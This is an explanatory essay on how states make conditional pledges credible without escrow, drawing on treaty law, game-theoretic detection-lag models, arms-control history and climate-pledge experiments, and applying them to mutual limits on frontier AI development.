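# How states make conditional pledges credible without escrow or refunds

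## What escrow and refunds do, and why states lack them

A conditional pledge is a promise to act, or to refrain from acting, that applies only if named others do something specified. Governments make such pledges when each would gain from joint restraint but none wants to hold back alone. For example, one state may promise to cut its missiles if a rival does the same, or a group of states may promise to accept a pollution limit once enough of their neighbors do. These promises are hard to make believable. Private parties have a good solution called an assurance contract, in which an organizer keeps contributions only if they reach a set total and otherwise refunds them. This depends on escrow, in which a third party holds the money until a stated condition is met. States can rarely arrange escrow, so they have built substitutes. Governments that want mutual limits on frontier AI (the most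 capable AI systems at a given time) would have to use the same substitutes.

### Ten people and a footbridge

Suppose ten neighbors want a footbridge that costs 1,000, and the bridge is worth 150 to each of them. Each deposits 100 with a custodian, perhaps a bank or a crowdfunding site. If the deposits reach 1,000 by the deadline, the custodian pays the builder and each neighbor ends up 50 better off. If they reach only 900, the custodian repays everyone in full.

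Without the custodian, the neighbors pay the builder directly. If nine pay and the tenth doesn't, the bridge is left unfinished and each of the nine loses 100. Anyone who expects this keeps their money, including people who would gladly pay for a finished bridge.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, separates this fear of wasted effort from the better-known temptation to free ride. In Tabarrok's example, a town must raise a dike to six feet or flood. A person who works while the others stay home loses 100. A person who stays home while the others work gets 950, against 900 for joining in. If the mayor promises to start only when enough workers turn up, nobody risks losing 100, but staying home while the others work still brings more than joining in. To remove the temptation to free ride as well, the mayor has to require everybody,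 so that one absentee means no dike. The footbridge contract has this stricter form, since it needs all ten deposits.

Even with refunds, the scheme can fail. If each neighbor expects somebody to hold out, none of them gains by depositing, and if signing up takes even a little effort, none of them will. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, observed this in the laboratory. Groups of ten had two minutes to pledge 300 experimental dollars to projects worth about 600 to the group on average. Campaigns that started slowly failed, typically by a wide margin, even though refunds were complete. A 20% bonus for early contributors, payable only if the campaign failed, raised the success rate by more than half. Refunds remove the risk of loss, but contributors still have to guess what the others will do, and states have to make the same guess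 without refunds.

### What the custodian does

The footbridge custodian does three jobs. It holds the money, so contributors can't back out after the total reaches 1,000. It counts the money and decides whether the condition was met, so the neighbors can't dispute the result. It returns the money if the project fails, which protects those who contributed early.

One modest institution can do all this because the pledge is money, which is easy to store, count and return, and because a court backs the custodian. Even within one country, this arrangement becomes harder to sustain as the stakes grow. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, notes that courts often make a losing party post a bond to cover the final award, and that in the fight between Texaco and Pennzoil over Getty Oil the required bond was much larger than a bonding agency could cover. Between states,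 there is usually no court to require a bond.

### The same contract as a treaty

Ten states might each be willing to stop building some weapon if all ten stop. States usually make such a commitment through a treaty, a written agreement between states under international law. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets the general rules for treaties.

A state usually signs an important treaty subject to ratification, the later act by which it accepts the treaty's duties. Until then, its only duty under the treaty is to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that this gap gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The treaty's duties begin when it enters into force. Treaties among many states commonly require a set number of ratifications for this, and some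 also require that certain kinds of state be among those ratifying.

That number works like the footbridge threshold. If the ten-state treaty enters into force on the tenth ratification, no state has to stop building weapons after only nine. The treaty also has a custodian of sorts, the depositary, which is often the UN Secretary-General or one of the governments. The depositary collects the instruments of ratification and announces when enough have arrived. But it holds only these documents, and the states keep their weapons and the factories that make them.

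A reservation is a statement by which a state, on signing or joining a treaty, excludes or changes some of the terms as they apply to itself. A state that makes one is a little like a neighbor who deposits 70 and asks the custodian to count it as 100. The negotiators can forbid reservations altogether. If they don't, the Vienna Convention still requires every party to accept a reservation when few states negotiated the treaty and its full application among all of them was an essential condition of each one's consent. The ten-state bargain nearly fits this description.

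Many treaties have a clause that lets parties withdraw. Without one, the Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties intended it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 55, unless the text provides otherwise, a treaty does not end merely because membership has dropped below the number that brought it into force. If three of the ten parties leave, the other seven still owe their restraint. This is easy to miss if one thinks of the entry threshold as an assurance contract. The threshold protects states only until the treaty enters into force, so a drafter who wants the condition to keep operating has to add a separate provision.

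Finally, states often make a non-binding political commitment instead of a treaty. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and clarifies international law, is still working out how to define one. In June 2026 the chair of its drafting committee presented a provisional text. In *Non-legally binding international agreements*, Fife (2026) summarizes the text's definition as a written agreement that "as such does not create any rights or obligations" under international law. Fife adds that such an agreement may still have legal relevance, for instance as evidence of how states read a treaty.

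### Why each job is hard between states

In March 1981 the US State Department made a conditional pledge with no third party holding anything to secure it. The department announced that the United States "would not undercut" SALT II, an arms treaty with the Soviet Union that it had never ratified, provided the Soviets reciprocated.

Escrow usually cannot stop a state from backing out, because states usually pledge conduct over years, such as not testing or not building, and no custodian can hold future conduct. The state keeps the means to break its pledge, and no outside body can compel it to comply. Lipson notes that a signatory can always withdraw in practice, whether or not the treaty gives it the legal right. Instead of an escrowed asset, the state stakes its reputation, which Guzman (2003), in *The Design of International Agreements*, calls a form of collateral, because a state known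 for breaking agreements gets less in exchange for its next promise. This collateral is weak when a state already has a bad reputation and so has little to lose, or when outsiders cannot tell who broke the deal, as is often the case.

Deciding whether the condition has been met is no easier. The footbridge custodian only has to read a bank balance, but evidence about whether a rival has stopped developing a missile is contested, and the rival holds most of it. A depositary can't settle the question, because it checks only whether documents are in proper form. In 1984 President Reagan sent Congress a report alleging Soviet violations of several arms agreements, including SALT II. The Soviets rejected the charges and made their own against the United States. The joint commission that the two governments had set up could only consult, so each government judged the charges for itself.

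A serious breach by one party lets the others suspend or end the treaty, but the Vienna Convention's procedure can be slow enough for a good deal of building to happen in the meantime. A state that wants to suspend or end the treaty must notify the other parties and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must look for a peaceful settlement, and a state can start the Convention's own dispute procedure only after twelve months without one.

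States are least able to replace the refund. When a treaty ends, Article 70 of the Convention releases the parties from further duties but preserves the legal situation that their performance created. It gives a state that dismantled its missiles under the treaty no claim to new ones. The Convention comes closer to a refund when a treaty was invalid from the start, for example because of fraud. The parties can then ask each other to restore the earlier position "as far as possible". But if a state stopped work for three years while a competitor continued, nobody can give it back that time. Reagan made a similar point in June 1985, when he described certain Soviet violations, including the flight-testing of a new missile, as "by their very nature, irreversible".

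Existing remedies mostly address future harm. At the World Trade Organization, a state that wins a case may suspend trade concessions up to the level of the continuing harm, and must stop when the breach stops. Guzman points out that the winning state gets nothing for the harm already done. A state that restrains itself first therefore bears the loss if others break their pledges, so every state has a reason to prefer going second.

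### Why states choose weak enforcement

States often turn down strong enforcement even when they could have it. Of 100 treaties in an earlier survey that Guzman cites, only 20 had any dispute resolution provisions, and 12 of those 20 were bilateral investment treaties. Governments routinely negotiate complex agreements and then deliberately make them unenforceable, though businesses that did the same with a contract would look foolish.

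Lipson starts from the finding that informal agreements are the most common form of international cooperation. A treaty publicly stakes a nation's reputation, which leaders sometimes want to avoid. An informal deal is quick, can be kept quiet, avoids a ratification fight, and is easier to change or drop. States also use informal agreements for major matters, such as settling the Cuban missile crisis.

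Guzman accepts that domestic politics explains part of this but rejects the argument from flexibility. Each state wants flexibility for itself and firmness from its partner, and a pair of states that wanted flexibility could write an escape clause into a binding treaty. Guzman instead points to who receives the penalty. When a company breaks a contract, the damages it pays go to the other side, but when a state breaks a treaty, it loses reputation and its partner gains almost nothing. Because this is a net loss to the pair, two states that think a breach is fairly likely may prefer to keep the penalty small.

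A dispute clause can raise compliance and still leave both states worse off. In a simple example, two states comply or cheat together, and each gets 5 if they comply and 0 if they cheat. Without a dispute clause they comply half the time, so each expects 2.5. With the clause, a violator loses 2 in reputation. If the clause raises compliance to 60%, each state expects 5 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 2.2, which is less than it would get without the clause. If compliance rises to 70%, each expects 2.9 and the clause is worth having. The break-even compliance rate is about 64%. If the penalty were money that the two states paid each other, the payments would cancel out, and each would expect 3.0 with the clause even at 60% compliance.

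The lack of escrow matters because a deposit that passes to the injured side penalizes the violator without reducing the two sides' combined gains. Yet states almost never agree to money damages. Outside commerce, the only exception Guzman knew of was in the European Union, in limited circumstances. Guzman can only guess at the reasons, among them the political damage from paying or accepting such money and the ease of refusing to pay. The figures in the example are invented, and Guzman leaves formal tests of the theory to others. The theory also assumes that governments bargain toward the best joint result, which is optimistic. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it implies that a harsher penalty can make a state less willing to sign a conditional pledge.

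Some studies of individual contracting suggest that coercive sanctions crowd out the parties' own habits of keeping their word. In *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, Scott and Stephan explore whether heavy outside enforcement could have the same effect on states.

States are left with partial substitutes for escrow and refunds. Some make it harder to back out, as when a government writes its pledge into domestic law. Others, such as a reciprocity clause that makes one party's duty depend on another's performance, reduce what a state can lose by acting early. States have also used actual deposits, but only rarely.

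| Custodian's job | Devices that partly replace it | What they leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a party backing out once the condition is met | Legislation, penalties, deposits | A legislature can repeal its own law; a determined state can absorb a penalty |
| Decide whether the condition was met | Verification | Inspectors can report facts, but governments still decide what to do about them |
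| Protect early movers from loss | Reciprocity clauses, staging (small matched steps), payments for verified results | They limit the next loss and do not undo the last one |

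## Working out whether a state would keep its pledge

When no custodian holds anything as security, a state keeps a conditional pledge only while it benefits more from keeping it than from breaking it. So it makes sense to work out the state's incentives before drafting any clauses.

Game theorists label a state's four possible payoffs with letters. T is what it gets by cheating on a rival that holds back. R is what it gets when both hold back, P when neither does, and S when it holds back and the rival cheats. If P is at least as large as R for either side, that side has no reason to make a deal.

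In a prisoner's dilemma, T is larger than R and P is larger than S. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat, although both prefer R to P. In an assurance game, R is larger than T, so a state that expects the other side to hold back wants to do the same, and cheats only if it fears the other side will cheat. The ten neighbors without a custodian were playing an assurance game, because a neighbor who kept the money got no bridge.

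### One race, two games

Analysts disagree about which game describes the race toward advanced AI. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, respond to critics of a pause who say that racing is each state's best choice whatever its rival does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. They argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to lead to war between great powers or loss of control over the AI. According to Roussel and colleagues, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, combine both readings in one model that includes states' beliefs about costs and timing.

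Roussel and colleagues built a model of their own in which either side can be right. Two states each choose to race or pause. Racing improves a state's odds of winning but carries a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hurts both. A safe win is worth 1, and the catastrophe costs each state C. Suppose the states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and a state that races against a paused rival wins 82% of the time (one of the paper's own settings). T is then 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C), and similar sums give the rest:

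| Payoff to a state | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| R: both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| P: both race | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| S: it pauses, the rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma when C is 1 and an assurance game when C is 3, with the switch at about 1.6. When C is above about 8.9, a state would pause even if its rival raced. Between those two thresholds, each state has to guess whether its rival will pause. When C is 3, pausing is the better choice only if the state thinks its rival is more than about 48% likely to pause.

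The model is crude because the states choose only once and both face the same known C. Someone also wins even when both pause, so a "pause" here is closer to a careful delay than a ban. But the model makes the disagreement much more specific. Two people who agree about the technology can disagree about the game because they disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be, or how much the winner would gain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

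### What evidence would tell the games apart

Public statements are poor evidence that a state would keep its pledge. A state that means to cheat also wants its rival to hold back, so it has good reason to announce that it will pause if the other does. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. But signing required little sacrifice from those governments, so it is almost no evidence of what they would do if they could get ahead in secret.

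Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a state's intentions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the United States and China are really racing. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China is not, at least in public, behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Washington has even let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government would be very unlikely to allow if it were convinced that the winner would take everything.

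That looks like evidence for a smaller T, but it may also reflect policymakers dismissing superintelligence as science fiction, a possibility Rendall and colleagues note. Governments that dismiss it are not weighing its dangers either, and their preferences could change quickly once they took it seriously.

Private records help when historians can get them, though they are still open to interpretation. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred the risk of an unlimited arms race to any agreement they could conceivably get, which would put P above R. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International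 Cooperation*, thinks Dulles did want the race to end but was holding out for better terms.

Fearon suggests that leaders who want a deal and fear only cheating should be unhappy about that obstacle and actively looking for better monitoring. Dulles, by contrast, supported the 1955 "Open Skies" inspection proposal mainly to divert pressure for arms control.

Fearon is also skeptical of assigning a situation to one game, because most of the argument ends up being about what the preferences are. A practical alternative is to try several plausible sets of payoffs. A pledge is unreliable if the state would keep it only under the most favorable set.

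### How long cheating can go unseen

In an assurance game, two states will keep their pledges if each is confident the other will, but in a prisoner's dilemma they must also stand to lose future gains by cheating. Suppose they face the same choice every period, and each values a gain next period at a fraction d of the same gain now (90% if d is 0.9). If one state cheats, the other notices after L periods, and neither keeps its pledge from then on.

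A state that keeps its pledge gets R every period, which adds up to R / (1 − d). A state that cheats gets T for L periods and P from then on, which adds up to [T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d). Keeping the pledge is at least as good when

R ≥ T × (1 − d^L) + P × d^L

or, after rearranging,

d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The numerator, T − R, is what the cheater gains each period before discovery, and the denominator, T − P, is how far its payoff falls afterwards. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the fraction is 2/4, or 0.5. At d = 0.9 the pledge holds with a detection lag of six periods, since 0.9^6 is 0.53, but not seven, since 0.9^7 is 0.48. At d = 0.8 it holds with a lag of three periods (0.51) but not four (0.41). If T is below R, as in an assurance game, the fraction is negative and the pledge holds however long detection takes.

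Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time and uses it to show that lopsided deals are harder to enforce. Suppose the terms give one side 3.5 and the other 2.5, with everything else unchanged. At d = 0.9, the favored side would keep its pledge at lags of up to nine periods, but the other side would cheat at any lag above four. The deal needs both sides to comply, so it can survive a lag of at most four periods.

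The pledges in the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty were credible because each side could easily tell if the other had resumed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and could then resume its own. The section on verification covers how inspectors and satellites help states detect violations sooner.

A state that passes this test may still break its pledge. The calculation assumes the harshest available response to cheating, a permanent end to cooperation. With a milder response, the lag would have to be shorter for the state to pass. Two states that pass can still end up at P if each expects the other to cheat.

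### When the test gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that a cheater gets only P per period once it is caught. This assumption fails if the breach wins a lasting advantage. If the cheater in the example still gets 2 per period after discovery, the fraction rises to 2/3, and at d = 0.9 the pledge survives a lag of three periods instead of six. If the cheater still gets 3 or more, the pledge holds only if the breach is caught instantly, however patient the state is. Fearon notes that in a civil war, the faction that takes power may use it to eliminate its opponents, which leaves nobody to retaliate.

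For AI, the most important uncertainty may be whether superintelligence could undermine nuclear deterrence. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that it could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite doubters. Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, and others think espionage would soon erase any lead. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, so a government deciding whether to cheat would act on its own guess.

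The formula also assumes that the injured state carries out its threat. But after a breach, both sides would get 3 from returning to mutual restraint and only 1 from ending cooperation. If the cheater expects forgiveness, it expects R after discovery, so the fraction becomes 1 and the pledge fails however short the lag. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) therefore requires an agreement to make sense for the group as well as for each member. By that standard, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, though depending on the problem, three can be too many or 200 can count as few.

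One repair is to make the punisher gain from punishing. Suppose S is 0 and the cheater must hold back for one period as a penance while its victim does not. The victim gets 5 instead of 3, so it has no reason to forgive early. At d = 0.9, with a lag of one period, the cheater gains 2 and then loses 3 in the next period. That loss is worth 2.7 today, so cheating leaves the cheater worse off. The cheater also does better by accepting the penance than by putting it off. With a longer lag, the penance must also last longer.

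Roussel and colleagues' model contains a worse version of the problem, in which C is still 3 but one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time when both behave alike. The laggard now does better to race even if the leader pauses. The leader still does better to keep pausing, because it has more to fear from a catastrophe than from the laggard. A clever laggard would therefore know that the leader's threat to resume racing was empty.

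Finally, a government may care too little about the future. In the example, a pledge fails even with a lag of one period if d is below 0.5. Fearon doubts that leaders' personal impatience explains much, and points instead to unstable governments, elections and domestic pressure to renege. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces a four-year election cycle. If d is 0.9 but there is a 20% chance each period that a new government will scrap the deal, the effective d is 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and the longest lag the pledge can survive drops from six periods to two.

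### Patience makes bargaining harder

All of this suggests that patient governments make the best partners, but Fearon's main contribution is to show that patience can also delay agreement by giving states more reason to hold out for better terms. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and they nearly always have several to choose from, which each side ranks differently. In Fearon's model, two states first hold out over which of two deals to adopt, and whoever gives in first gets the worse one. They then play the repeated prisoner's dilemma under those terms.

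A state that cares a lot about the future gains more from better terms, because it expects to live with them for a long time, and it loses relatively little by waiting another year for them. Both sides therefore hold out longer. In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more than the worse one, and leaders discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, the average delay is one year, and the chance of agreement within a year is 63%. If leaders discounted by only 2%, the average delay would be five years. In the earlier example, the same change would raise the longest survivable detection lag from about seven years to about 35.

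Faster equilibria also exist, and Fearon concedes that theory gives no clear answer once states can make compromise offers. The historical evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody can measure a government's discount rate well. Still, the argument fits some otherwise puzzling cases. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, the United States and the European Community bargained hard because they expected the result to bind them, and they let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

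Past treaty negotiations make cheating look like a smaller problem than it is, because states that expect cheating seldom negotiate seriously.

### Making the promise easier to believe

A pledge that a state seems unlikely to keep may be fixable. *Credible Commitments and International Cooperation* (Leeds 2000) uses a game-theoretic model to study when agreements can work without an outside enforcer. Leeds argues that the temptation to defect does not always prevent a useful agreement, and that even when the risk is high, some provisions can act as guarantees by constraining the parties' own future behavior and protecting their partners.

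A state lowers T when it constrains itself. If giving up some of the equipment it would need to cheat cuts T from 5 to 4, the fraction drops to 1/3 and the survivable lag at d = 0.9 rises from six periods to ten. Protecting the partner raises S. In the AI example with C at 3, raising S from −0.19 to −0.10 would mean a state needs about 30% confidence before it pauses, down from 48%. Small matched steps, which a later section covers, work partly by limiting what either side can lose at once.

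A conditional pledge also contains a threat not to hold back if the other state doesn't, and an assurance to hold back if it does. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that scholars have studied threats at length but neglected assurances. They study coercion, in which one state makes a demand of another and promises to leave it alone if it complies. Power makes the coercing state's threat more believable but its assurance less so, because a strong state can easily make further demands. A reputation for restraint helps because it gives the state something to lose, much like the reputational collateral Guzman describes, and is a sign of limited aims.

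In March 2018, 1,028 Americans took part in a survey experiment about an imagined crisis in 2025, in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. Some read that China was militarily stronger in the region, and others that the United States was. Some read that China had kept an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

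On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority made China's threat about 0.40 points more credible and its assurance about 0.18 points less credible. A record of keeping the Vietnam deal made the assurance about 0.34 points more credible, had no detectable effect on the threat's credibility, and made respondents about 13% less willing to resist.

These effects are modest, and they come from members of the public reading a short story. Officials with intelligence briefings might respond differently. The reasoning still applies fairly well to mutual restraint, and it suggests that the state in the lead will have the most trouble convincing others that it will hold back. A good record also takes time to build, and a state can damage it later. Before dismantling Libya's nuclear program in 2003, Muammar Gaddafi repeatedly sought and got assurances that the United States would not push for regime change.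 In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his government.

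## Deciding whether to make an offer conditional

A state can act regardless of what others do, promise to act only if they do, or promise a firm minimum and add more if others join. The European Union took the last approach in 2010, when it offered to raise its planned emissions cut from 20% to 30%. Indonesia similarly pledged an unconditional 29% cut, and up to 40% with support from abroad. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, count more than 120 countries whose climate commitments explicitly depend on foreign money or on other countries' policies. Most of the evidence about this choice therefore comes from climate policy.

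### What each offer does to a rival's choice

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and S is 0. If one state binds itself to hold back whatever happens, its rival gets 5 by cheating and 3 by holding back, so the rival cheats. If the state binds itself to hold back only when the rival does, the rival gets 1 by cheating and 3 by holding back, so the rival holds back. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) also states that a conditional commitment is enough to overcome a prisoner's dilemma, while an unconditional one is not.

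In an assurance game, an unconditional commitment can be enough, because the rival no longer has to fear being cheated. A state that can't tell which game it is in is safer making its offer conditional, provided it can bind itself and quickly see what the rival does. But if two states each promise to act only if the other does, both can keep their promises without ever acting.

A state might act without conditions because others may follow its example. In *Leading-by-Example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2021) pooled experiments on public goods, which benefit everyone in a group regardless of who pays for them. When players saw a leader's contribution before choosing their own, they gave persistently more and coordinated better than when everyone chose at once.

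One state's emission cuts may also affect what it costs other states to cut. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?*, Underdal, Hovi and colleagues (2012) estimated that a cut by any major emitter, such as the European Union or China, would make cutting cheaper for all the others and widen the range of deals that everyone could accept. But the savings seemed too small to change policy much without a deal, and domestic politics tended to favor powerful groups that stood to lose from stricter limits.

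A state can compromise by pledging a firm minimum and a conditional addition. The minimum requires some sacrifice, so it is better evidence of intent than a promise that may never apply. The addition gives other states something to bargain for, though a larger minimum leaves the state less to add.

### How the public reacts

Aklin and colleagues surveyed at least 1,000 people in each of ten high-emitting countries in October 2021, the week before the Glasgow climate summit. In the first experiment, respondents said what percentage cut in emissions their country should promise by 2030. Later they read about a foreign country's pledge, set relative to their first answer, and chose again. Someone who had said 30% might read that the other country would make an unconditional cut of 20%, 30% or 40%, or that it would cut 20% or 30% unconditionally and another 10 points if others agreed to do the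 same.

Only the firm 40% made people want larger cuts at home, and only slightly. The firm 30% with a conditional 10 points did not. A firm 20% with a conditional 10 points made people want smaller cuts than a firm 30% did. It made no consistent difference whether respondents saw the foreign country as similar to their own. (The pooled results leave out Germany because of a coding error.)

In the second experiment, respondents chose which of two imaginary developing countries should get climate aid first. Making the last 10 points of a pledge depend on aid usually reduced support for a country. It raised support only when the country also made a large firm commitment, which few developing countries do. In the third experiment, people compared pledges their own government could make. They preferred modest pledges to be firm, but making the last 10 points of the most ambitious pledges depend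 on other countries raised support by about 5 percentage points. A condition may therefore reassure voters at home more than it persuades voters abroad.

A survey experiment in China supports the same conclusion. Hovi and Skodvin (2016), in *Climate Governance and the Paris Agreement*, summarize the work of Bernauer, Dong and colleagues, who asked how Chinese citizens viewed the move from the reciprocal approach of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol to the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. They found strong support for Chinese climate action that did not depend on reciprocity, though some respondents may have been reluctant to question government policy.

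Results elsewhere vary. Aklin and colleagues cite Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout, who found that people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States did want reciprocity, mainly out of a sense of fairness. Aklin and colleagues told all their own respondents that scientists consider an average cut of 30% necessary, which may have made a fixed duty seem natural.

### Conditions that are too easy to meet

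*Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) tests conditional promises in laboratory groups of one leader and three followers, with participants' own money at stake. A leader's promise could raise contributions if it was credible, or if carrying it out made a substantial difference to the followers, but both effects were significant only when the leader did not gain disproportionately from the group's efforts. A leading state that offers terms designed to preserve its lead should therefore expect a weak response.

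In *Climate clubs in the laboratory*, Casari and Tavoni (2024) found no benefit from adding a conditional option. They recruited 315 students in Bologna for five versions of a game, each with 21 groups of three that played 30 rounds. In each round, players could keep 12 points or give them to the group. A gift brought everyone 4 points if it came from the small player, 6 if it came from the medium player, and 8 if it came from the large player. Everyone ended a round with 18 points if all three gave and 12 if nobody did.

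In one version, players could choose to give only if at least one other player gave. About a third of choices were conditional, but the option didn't clearly change the rate of giving, which was 40.8% with it and 43.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers roughly estimate that more than four in five people who chose the condition would have given anyway. The condition protected people from being the only giver, but the people it protected mostly stopped giving, and the share of rounds in which nobody gave rose from 30% to 43%.

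Another reason may be the payoffs. If the other two gave, the medium player ended with 24 points by keeping its own and 18 by giving, and the other two still met each other's condition without it. If both had insisted that everyone give, the medium player would have ended with only 12 by keeping its points. A stricter condition removes the temptation to free ride, but it also lets a single holdout stop everything, as in the footbridge contract.

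### Filing rules instead of signing a treaty

In *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments*, Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues (2023) propose a conditional commitment mechanism, in which each state writes its own condition. They model it on the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, whose member US states promise to give all their electoral votes to the presidential candidate who wins the most votes nationwide. The promise takes effect only when members together hold 270 electoral votes, enough to decide the election (Electoral Vote Map, *What Is the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact?*, 2019).

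Until the Compact's members hold 270 electoral votes, joining does not change how a state awards its votes. National Popular Vote (2026), the group campaigning for the Compact, counts 18 states and the District of Columbia as members, with 222 votes. In November 2026, Democrats won control of five more states that together have 61 votes, so the Compact could reach 270 in 2027. PBS News' *Farewell to the electoral college?* (2026) describes the 18 as states run by Democrats. So far, the conditional offer has mostly attracted states that already leaned toward the change, and nobody has seen how members behave once the promise applies.

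Heitzig and colleagues generalize the idea from a single threshold to a rule. Each state passes a law stating the least it will do at each level of effort by the others. That minimum may rise as the others do more, but it may never fall. Anyone can then work out the largest set of actions that satisfies all the rules, and each law binds its state to do at least its share.

Suppose three states pass these laws on emission cuts:

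| State | Firm cut | First conditional offer | Second conditional offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 30% if B and C each cut at least 20% | None |
| B | None | 20% if A and C each cut at least 10% | 30% if A and C each cut at least 30% |
| C | None | 10% if A and B average at least 15% | 25% if A and B average at least 25% |

We can find the largest set of cuts that meets every state's conditions by starting with the highest offers: 30% from A, 30% from B and 25% from C. B will cut 30% only if C does, which C never offers, so B drops to 20%. A's condition still holds, because B and C cut 20% and 25%. A and B average exactly 25%, so C's top offer also holds. So A must cut 30%, B 20% and C 25%.

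Two smaller sets of cuts also fit the rules: 10%, 20% and 10%, or a 10% cut by A alone. If the states waited for one another, they could stay at the smallest set indefinitely, so the scheme requires the largest set.

The example also shows that stepped conditions can be fragile. If C withdraws its 25% offer, A's condition fails and the cuts shrink to 10%, 20% and 10%. If C repeals its law, only A's firm 10% remains. Heitzig and colleagues suggest smoother rules, such as a promise to match every two tons cut worldwide with one ton at home, up to a limit. A state in recession could then lower its offer, and the other states' duties would also shrink without new laws.

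In theory, the scheme works well. Heitzig (2025) proves that the scheme's stable outcomes, where no group of players could gain by changing their rules together, are exactly those that no group could improve on with a separate deal. Simulations have been less successful. In a simple two-country game, the countries would earn 1.442 in total without negotiation and 1.496 at best. Each could secure the best result by offering to cut 60% if the average cut reached 60%. Heitzig and colleagues' AI agents reached only about 1.47 and had mixed results in a fuller model of the world economy. The team blamed the learning method supplied by the competition's organizers.

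Enforcement is the bigger problem. The simulations assumed that every country complied, and Heitzig and colleagues accept that weakly binding laws would need monitoring and penalties, as a treaty would. They hope that citizens in some countries could sue their own governments. Countries have no equivalent of the Supreme Court that the Compact's members share. Because one country's law triggers another's, A would still owe a 30% cut if C passed its law and then ignored it, unless A had made its offer depend on verified cuts. *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments* (Oechssler, 2026) extends the approach to a broader class of dilemmas but still relies on binding commitments.

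### One number or many

In the three-state example, each state chose its own figures. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested whether negotiators do better with one number for everyone. They recruited 500 people in Munich to play in groups of four. In the main experiments, the players in each group had different amounts of money and benefited differently from a shared project.

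Some groups negotiated individual commitments, in which each player bound only itself. Others had to agree unanimously on a list of contributions tailored to each player. In a third set of groups, each player proposed a minimum contribution for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part. The table shows average contributions as a share of the amount that was best for the group.

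| What players negotiated | Agreements enforced | Agreements not enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Individual commitments | 45% | 34% |
| Tailored list | 48% | 34% |
| Uniform minimum | 83% | 52% |

The uniform minimum is a simple conditional offer, because a player who proposes a high number has to meet it only if everyone else proposed at least as much. Tailored lists failed mostly because only 43% of those negotiations ended in agreement, although the groups that did agree committed to 87% of the best amount. When the researchers made all four players identical, the two methods performed about equally (58% for tailored lists and 57% for the uniform minimum). A single number therefore seems to work better when parties are unequal because they don't have to argue about who owes what.

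But the lowest proposal applies to all, so one reluctant state could reduce the commitment to almost nothing. Schmidt and Ockenfels suggest starting with a few major countries.

### How much of this applies to governments

Of these experiments, Schmidt and Ockenfels's unenforced version is closest to the situation states face. Players promised 78% of the best amount under the uniform minimum and delivered 52%. The researchers suggest that many people dislike breaking a promise even when they would gain by it. The players were students earning about 20 euros, and governments have more at stake.

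Surveys are limited in a different way because they measure public opinion, which is only one influence on policy. Aklin and colleagues acknowledge that governments may aim conditional pledges at interest groups or officials who follow negotiations closely. They also cite Rowan's 2022 finding that countries made more ambitious pledges under the Paris Agreement when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners only pledged more. Trading partners may face similar pressures, so one country's policies may not have caused another's pledges. Still, the finding suggests that a conditional offer is more persuasive when the state making it is already acting.

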